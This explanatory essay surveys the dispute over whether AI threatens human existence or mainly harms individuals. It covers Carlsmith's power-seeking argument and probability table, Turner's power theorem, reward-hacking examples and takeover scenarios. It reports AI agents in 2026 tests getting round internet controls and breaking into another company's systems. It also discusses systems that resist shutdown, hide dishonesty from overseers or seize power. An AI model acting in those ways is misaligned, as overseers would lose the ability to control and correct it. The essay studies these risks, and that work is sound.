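# Is AI a threat to human existence or mainly to individual people? The arguments and the evidence

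## What the two groups of critics disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do with their minds, such as writing, recognizing faces or judging whether someone will repay a loan. The best-known kind is the large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of it. These models run chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies now also use them as AI agents, which take many steps on their own, such as running programs or using websites.

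Many people think that AI does serious damage or soon will, but they disagree about what the damage is. Some fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Others point to people whom AI has already hurt, such as a man held by police because face-recognition software wrongly matched him to someone else, or a woman whose face somebody put into a pornographic film. Many people who study these harms think that warnings about extinction make matters worse.

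People on both sides also worry about societal breakdown, meaning the failure of institutions that a society depends on, such as courts, elections, paid work and shared sources of fact. A society may or may not recover from such a breakdown.

Individual harm is injury to an identifiable person's life, health, liberty, income, privacy or dignity. Present harm is wider and covers any harm that AI systems already in use are causing to individuals or groups. A program that overrates the danger posed by black defendants harms them as a group, even if no single defendant can prove that the score was the reason he was denied bail.

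### Three meanings of "existential"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "existential", which can mean extinction, in which every human being dies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the philosopher Toby Ord uses it more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of civilization and a dystopia from which humanity could never escape. Ord's definition requires permanence, so the Black Death would not count, because Europe recovered after losing a third or more of its people. AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, would count if that control were permanent, even if people were healthy and well fed.

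"Existential" also has an everyday sense, as in "existential crisis", where the threat is to whatever makes a life worth living. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports versions of this fear from interviews with people who had signed a public letter about AI. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, wondered what the average person would have left to do once machines draft summaries and write code. He thought of *Wall-E*, a film in which humans are content to do nothing. Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist, thought people without jobs might sing, dance and be with their families, or might be unable to buy food.

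In that scenario, nobody has to die and humans may stay in charge. It is a serious worry, but it concerns the future of work rather than human extinction. The term "existential risk" is best reserved for Ord's wider sense, which covers human extinction and any collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to limit it to extinction because that is what most people arguing about AI have in mind. Their definition is simpler, but it leaves out permanent control by machines, which many of the people warning about AI also fear.

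Both sides use their terms loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini does not distinguish between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence when she criticizes the focus on existential risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who takes existential risk very seriously, treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near synonyms. The distinctions matter because an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, so showing that AI will not end humanity does not rule out such an attack.

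### From a "blind spot" to the letters of 2023

The disagreement began before ChatGPT. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if AI exceeded human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. Crawford and Calo (2016), a scholar of technology and a law professor, argued in *Nature* that fears of this sort were distracting researchers from systems already in use. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that people fear computers will get too smart and take over the world, when "the real problem is that they're too stupid" and have taken it over already. After helping to organize four White House workshops on AI, Crawford and Calo were convinced that the field had a "major blind spot". Hospitals, courts, banks and employers were adopting AI, but there was no agreed method for assessing its effects on people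 over time.

One of their examples shows the kind of failure they had in mind. Researchers had tested a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely showed up in the records of people who went on to need further treatment, and the program learned to rate them as low-risk. Even a simple program can cause this kind of failure if a hospital trusts it without asking how the hospital's own practices shaped the data.

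Crawford and Calo criticized what researchers were focusing on. They did not argue that superintelligence was impossible, and they accepted that AI might help to reduce human prejudice.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the argument moved from journals to front pages. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the letter said, governments should make them stop. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

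Only two of the four questions in this "pause letter" are about existential risk, though people remember it as a document about doomsday. The letter asks whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The first two questions are about societal breakdown, though the phrase about fulfilling jobs also hints at a worry about meaning. The letter cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender and Gebru are among the most persistent critics of extinction talk.

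The next public warning, that May, was about only one danger, extinction. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signers ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 researchers and executives signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gathered the signatures.

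*Nature*'s editors soon replied in a 2023 editorial. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, they complained that doomsday talk spurs nations to race one another in building AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of rules. In August, Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in *Scientific American*. They began with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and fake pornography, and wrote that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat. They also listed wage theft by management software, discrimination in housing and health care, and the low pay of people who label disturbing material so that chatbots will not repeat it. Hanna and Bender regarded the extinction statement as corporate posturing, a charge that became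 known as the distraction argument.

### What the pause letter's signers had in mind

In the spring of 2023, the students Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers of the pause letter, received contributions from 37 people and spoke with 21. They report that almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario, though a reader of the replies to the letter could easily conclude that thousands of experts did.

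Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Vardi valued a public statement, from industry leaders among others, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. On extinction, Vardi said only that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that the present danger needed attention now. Others talked about convincing falsehoods, voice-cloning fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Most mentioned job losses. Some did accept the existential case, including James Koppel, who trains software engineers. Koppel argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humankind would be reason enough not to build such systems.

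This was a student project for a single course, and roughly three-quarters of the people approached did not take part. Thirty-seven respondents cannot represent 27,000 signers, and people with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves. But the students approached early signers, the experts whose names had given the letter its authority, so the doubts they recorded matter more than they normally would in such a small sample. Signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone expected extinction, whereas the 22-word statement was about little else, so signing it is better evidence that the person at least took the possibility seriously.

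### The Coxon episode

By the summer of 2026, incidents involving AI agents had become a new subject of debate. Peter Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models the same month. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow development.

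On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

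Coxon also wrote that those who make AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Some of his colleagues confirmed this account of their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. The posts show that the fear is real inside the companies, but they contain little argument about whether it is justified.

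Some people immediately suspected a publicity stunt, because frightening products sound powerful and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had written "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That answers the charge of a deliberate stunt, at least for Coxon himself. It does not answer the science writer Philip Ball's version of the charge, in which a sincere warning can still be a product of hype. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued in October that the industry has spent years teaching the public to see its engineers as geniuses with uniquely dangerous creations, and that the engineers now seem to believe it themselves.

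The size of the audience also doesn't show whether a warning is true. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's posts with a very similar resignation message from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and one from Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, which drew about a million. Public opinion had changed much more than the message. Between February and September, opposition to the data centres that AI runs on had grown into a majority across the United States. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and which spreads true warnings as easily as false ones.

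Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

### Four questions inside one quarrel

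When Coxon and Hanna disagree about the greatest danger from AI, they disagree about whom AI harms, when, how certain the harm is and who is to blame. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others.

Extinction would affect everybody, rich and poor, and all the generations that would otherwise have followed, whereas AI's present harms fall unevenly. Crawford and Calo cited evidence that the drawbacks of AI systems disproportionately affect people already disadvantaged by race, sex or poverty. Someone can therefore rank present harms first out of concern for justice, without having a view on whether superintelligence is possible.

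Timing no longer separates the two groups of critics, though it used to be the simplest way to describe the split. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, still used "long-term risks" and "existential threats" as if they were the same thing. But Hinton said that year that he had once thought general AI was decades away and had since brought the date forward, and Coxon's colleagues speak of the end of this decade. Meanwhile, some of the harms that the other group describes are slow. Crawford and Calo wanted research into sustained effects on whole populations, and Hanna and Bender warned that the longer synthetic text spreads in public life, the harder it gets to find a trustworthy source. That damage could take a generation to show fully.

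People disagree more sharply about how much certainty a warning needs. A wrongful arrest leaves a police file and a person who can testify, but extinction can leave no such record beforehand, so anyone who warns of it has to infer what stronger systems would do from how present ones behave. Many critics distrust any argument of this kind. Koppel argues that even a small probability of extinction is enough to justify concern because the loss would be total. Two people could agree on every fact about today's AI and still disagree about whether such a warning is justified.

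The two groups agree more about who is to blame than the tone of the debate suggests. Coxon accuses the AI companies of recklessness, while Hanna and Bender accuse the same companies of exploiting workers, taking artists' work without payment and selling shoddy products. The groups disagree about whether the AI system itself is a source of danger. People who fear a takeover worry that it could be, through misalignment, which is a system's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend. In 2023, Hanna and Bender compared a language model to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, and said that only the people selling and using it had agency. That comparison suited a chatbot that only answered questions, but it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face less well. A critic can reply that people built those agents, ran the test and failed to secure it.

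Critics also accuse the companies of spreading the fear. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that their warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Coxon instead criticises the companies for building AI even though they believe the warnings.

### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

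Journalists and researchers usually call the people who study existential risk "AI safety" and the people who study present harms "AI ethics". The names are convenient and hard to avoid, but they wrongly suggest that the first group has no interest in morality and the second has no interest in preventing accidents. The end of humanity is also an ethical question, and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is also unsafe.

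The labels fit some critics badly. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed the pause letter because of what he called AI's "extraordinary risks". When Struckman and Kupiec interviewed him, he was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, which is a standard "ethics" concern. But his main complaint was a safety engineer's objection that the industry practised "bad engineering", and he asked them to imagine a railway that moved fast and broke things.

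Party politics doesn't reliably show which group a critic belongs to either. Sanders, Bender and Hanna would all call themselves critics of the technology companies. But when Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, months before the Coxon affair, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated it as a descent into "doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast.

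Some of the people closest to the summer's break-ins belong to neither group. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. He thought that if the immediate danger is software agents accessing systems they shouldn't, better security practice may be a more achievable first step.

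## The argument that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity

The best-known argument that AI poses an existential risk concerns misalignment, in which a system's aims differ from what people want. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so an advanced system may end up with an aim that is slightly or badly wrong. Its abilities may grow quickly once AI does the work of improving AI. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruptions, so a very capable system may resist when people try to correct it. If it succeeds, humans may never regain control.

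Bostrom developed much of this argument in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. The most careful version is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was working for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy at the time. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, put a probability on each, and arrived at an overall probability of about 5 per cent.

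Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident in their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book has three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares also helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

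Writers on this subject often say that a machine "wants" something, meaning that it makes and carries out plans to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.

### Wrong aims

Swoboda and colleagues use the story of King Midas to explain why it is difficult to specify an aim. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. In Russell's modern version, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

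Small versions of this have happened in laboratories. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the whole argument, describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers wanted another agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top edge. It learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall.

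A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. In environments with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from these cases. The agents were very simple, and their designers had to express the goal as a formula. A language model takes instructions in ordinary language and has learned what people care about from a vast amount of human writing. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, and it refused and gave good moral reasons.

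The model knew the right answer, which is an advance on the agent with the bucket. But a chatbot's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how an agent will act over many hours of unsupervised work. A system can also know what people value without aiming at it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that aims to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent or teaching it what humans mean by "good" wouldn't make it try to win.

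Some misalignment is close to certain, but it may not matter much. Thorstad imagines a system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea, which would make it misaligned but not dangerous. The argument for existential risk depends on a much worse mistake, in which a system gives human control so little weight that it would sacrifice that control for something else.

### Why power is useful for almost any aim

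Bostrom argues that even a harmless-sounding aim can give an agent a reason to seek power. In his 2012 paper, he claimed that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These instrumental goals include survival, more resources, better technology and greater intelligence. Russell explains the goal of survival by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom also includes keeping one's present goals, because an agent that wants to make coffee can expect to make less of it if somebody reprograms it to make tea.

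In a simple example from an OpenAI experiment, two teams of AI players played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, so the hiders learned to take the ramps first and lock them away. Carlsmith, who uses this example, admits it is limited because the designers seem to have wanted to see whether the players would discover tools, and so did nothing to discourage them from seizing the ramps.

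Carlsmith also points out that plenty of misaligned behaviour doesn't involve seeking power. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid for two towns, and a fault in its aims makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People could get hurt, but the future of humanity would be safe. The danger would be different if the system sought more control, for example by breaking into other computers to plan its deliveries better or by stopping engineers from taking it off the grid.

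One objection is that many intelligent beings show little interest in power. The psychologist Steven Pinker joked in a 2018 book that women are a highly advanced intelligence that did not turn into ruthless conquistadors. Carlsmith replies that most people don't pursue great power because it would take too much effort for too little chance of success. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system much more capable than any human might be able to gain a great deal of power with that little effort.

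### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main criticism is that Bostrom combines three claims that need separate arguments: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few would commit a serious crime to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

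This also weakens Carlsmith's point about the cheque. Unlike picking up a cheque in the street, taking over the world would hurt everybody. To argue that AI would do it, Carlsmith needs to show that the system's other aims would not hold it back.

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. They treat an agent as moving between states, each of which carries a certain reward, and define the power of a state *s* like this:

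Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards. Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the reward schemes the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

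A simple example shows why an AI might avoid being shut down. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of three corners. Only the final outcome counts, and four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes at random. Switching off gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues suggested that agents of this kind would usually stop people from deactivating them if they could, and conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

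Thorstad accepts the proof but rejects the conclusion Turner and colleagues draw from it. They define an agent as having power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, which would also suit an agent that wants to save the whales. He also suggests replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep. Dreamland has more options than the room, so by the same theorem most reward schemes would favour going there. Either this trick would work on a real system, which would then be easy to make safe, or a clever system would recognise the trick, in which case counting options is a poor way to predict what it will do.

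His best reply to the shuffling argument is that training doesn't give an AI system its values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing can help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of those four options are crimes, but the average passer-by doesn't have a 75 per cent chance of committing one, because people's values are shaped by upbringing and character and aren't random either.

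This seems right, so the theorem cannot show that advanced AI is likely to seek power. The best answer to Thorstad is based on how AI is trained. Developers reward behaviour that looks good to them, which can differ from what is good. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that its developers penalize for lying. It may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid lies "that would get detected", and its record in training would be the same either way.

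Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. He wants an argument that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's premise is only that some of the systems in use would seek power in damaging ways. Thousands of well-behaved systems would not make up for a few very capable, badly behaved ones, unless the well-behaved systems helped people contain the others. They might do so, and Carlsmith expects people to have much better defences by then, including other AI systems.

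In summer 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. These incidents support the modest part of Bostrom's claim, that agents will sometimes take useful things nobody gave them, but they are far from showing that the catastrophic part is true.

### How quickly abilities could grow

The argument also depends on AI becoming much more capable than the people in charge of it, because people can fix a system that has bad aims but only ordinary abilities. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how AI could become that capable quickly, through a process now called an intelligence explosion. If a machine can improve its own intelligence, the improved machine will be better at making improvements, and the cycle may repeat until the machine is far more intelligent than humans.

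Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing about the human level would stop AI from improving further. When computers learn to do a task, they usually go on to do it much better than people. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

Pinker thinks this picture rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however one defines the word, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just before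 it reaches the human level. Alexander recalls that in 2022 GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem easily, and a model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

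Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether AI will surpass human ability, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters for how fast that could happen. Go has fixed rules, so a program can play millions of games against itself entirely on a computer. An AI system developing a new drug or a better chip needs laboratories and factories. Carlsmith notes that a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that improving an AI system may take computing power and real-world data as well as ingenuity.

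But Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He thinks humans would be in a precarious position if the most capable systems drove most scientific and economic growth and most of them sought power that people didn't want them to have, even if this situation took decades to develop. A slower rise would give people more time to respond.

Another objection is that ability alone doesn't make a system act. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which is the ability to predict and steer the world. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it can't drive the car. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it is less reassuring about the future, because companies have strong commercial reasons to combine prediction with action,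 as they do in AI agents.

### Chances to intervene

Many critics think people would stop a dangerous system in time, even if the argument so far is right. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had changed his mind about the danger, though he was more worried about malicious people than about superintelligence.

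*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), gives the fullest version of this argument. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without us only if machines ran the entire economy, from mining and shipping to building power plants. That would take a long time because robotics is progressing much more slowly than software, and people could change course at each major step. Similarly, an AI system can't fire a missile unless someone has connected it to one.

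Swoboda and colleagues divide these opportunities into those that come before superintelligence exists and those that come after, and they have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence could earn money by trading, persuade people to work for it, and break into military networks. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it could store copies of itself in many places or make itself essential to the power grid.

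This reply relies heavily on the word "superintelligence", since anything that fits the definition would be hard to stop. Real systems could be far better than people at some things and still fail at others. Carlsmith is more careful. He warns against ruling out strategies that humans haven't thought of, but also against treating "better than human" as "able to do anything". A system that tried to gain power would need to hide from companies and governments, find computing power and get through defences that had also improved.

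Swoboda and colleagues think the earlier opportunities are better, because nobody would yet have to outwit a superintelligence. Those opportunities would work only if people recognized that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone capable of building it then held back. New models have often had abilities that their makers didn't predict, and developers still understand little of what happens inside them. Cooperation also has a poor record. No laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

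Carlsmith gives several reasons not to count on smaller accidents, which he calls "warning shots", to frighten everyone into caution before a catastrophe. Seeing a problem doesn't solve it, and a hasty fix may only teach a system to hide its behaviour better. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what their overseers will notice, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Even if the warnings are clear, some companies or governments may carry on because they think the risk is small or the potential reward is large, and their more cautious rivals will feel pressure to keep up. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

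He also gives examples of people turning down a powerful technology. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build far fewer reactors, and the world has largely refused to clone human beings. Richards and colleagues are right that there will be many opportunities to stop, which is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. But there is still reason to worry, because taking each opportunity requires somebody to give up money or power when a competitor might not.

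### How would everyone die?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI companies who takes many of AI's dangers seriously. When Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He was harsher a year later, after Coxon's resignation, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). There he argues that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts this outcome explain it with any sophistication. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt the best so far, but finds it weak and unconvincing. He also thinks people who predict a war between humans and machines know very little about war.

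*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a way AI could kill humanity. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, decides that humans are in its way, and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker quotes the scenario with disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

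The hard part of causing extinction is killing the survivors, as Marcus's objection would suggest. Humans live on every continent and on remote islands, and an epidemic that kills almost everyone still leaves people who could rebuild. The scenario covers them in half a sentence. In it, humanity loses control well before the first death, because Consensus-1 already has a worldwide industrial base that runs without human workers.

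Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can reply that nobody should expect to know the details. An amateur playing a Go program can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. The reply is partly right, because a superintelligence might well think of methods that no human has. But the amateur is confident because of many earlier games played under the same rules. Nobody has ever seen a machine try to take over the world, so a general confidence that the more intelligent side would win isn't enough without some account of how.

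The better reply is that existential risk doesn't require everyone to die. Carlsmith's argument is about one or many AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all humans. He compares our possible position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the world even though no single person or institution rules it. An AI takeover might even be largely peaceful, if machines gained influence by selling goods and services that people wanted, and Marcus's objection doesn't apply to that outcome.

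Many AI safety advocates make the same distinction. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports wide agreement among advocates that a superintelligence could take over the world and would be inclined to do so. It describes whether humans would then die out as "more controversial". Marcus has therefore found a weakness in the claim that everyone dies, which appears in the book's title and in Coxon's posts. This weakness is much less of a problem for the claim that humans could permanently lose control.

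### People who use AI to make weapons

AI could also lead to catastrophe for humanity without having aims of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe how people could use it to create weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, researchers reported that an AI system for designing medicines could design poisons just as easily. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Similar methods might one day help someone make a disease more lethal or more contagious. Language models add to the danger because they can explain expert knowledge to people with no training, and laboratory tools are getting cheaper.

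A design on a computer is far from a working weapon, because somebody still has to make the substance and spread it. But this route requires fewer assumptions than a takeover, because some people already want to kill large numbers of others. The open question is how much AI would help them.

Even Richards and colleagues, who think that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths. They worry more about unintelligent systems than highly intelligent ones, particularly if a government lets flawed software launch nuclear weapons. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows simple rules stored on a tape.

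Deaths on that scale would still not be an existential catastrophe. Marcus's question about the survivors is even harder to answer in this scenario, because it involves no superintelligence that could find and kill them afterwards.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate covers only AI systems that seek power by themselves, up to 2070, and excludes deliberate misuse. His premises are about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

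| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
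| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is most hopeful about the two premises to which he gives 40 per cent. On the first of these, he expects it will be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thinks strong training against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. On the fifth premise, a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Humanity can survive that, and would have a powerful reason to act afterwards.

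The last premise, that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is not obvious. Some philosophers think a future controlled by machines could be good if the machines were conscious and wise. Carlsmith is open to sharing power with AI one day, but he wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

Small disagreements about the premises can change the result a lot. If the third probability is 80 per cent and the others stay the same, the result doubles to about 10 per cent. If Thorstad's arguments persuade someone to lower that probability to 5 per cent, the result is about 0.6 per cent. Someone who thinks today's AI agents make the first two premises almost certain can set both to 100 per cent and get just under 10 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admits that his own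 central estimate varies between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also make the answer too low. Most people hesitate to call anything more than 90 per cent likely. Six premises at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, and ten give 35, so dividing an argument into more steps can make its conclusion look less likely. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. In a world where dangerous AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, much worse damage would seem more plausible than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false. For example, a scientist might build a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. For this reason Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two.

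*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to how Carlsmith frames the problem. Carlsmith looks for the steps that would lead to disaster, each of which gives humanity another chance to escape. The reviewer would instead look for the steps that lead to lasting safety, any of which could fail. Soares similarly objects that it may be more natural to see many separate routes to catastrophe than one long chain.

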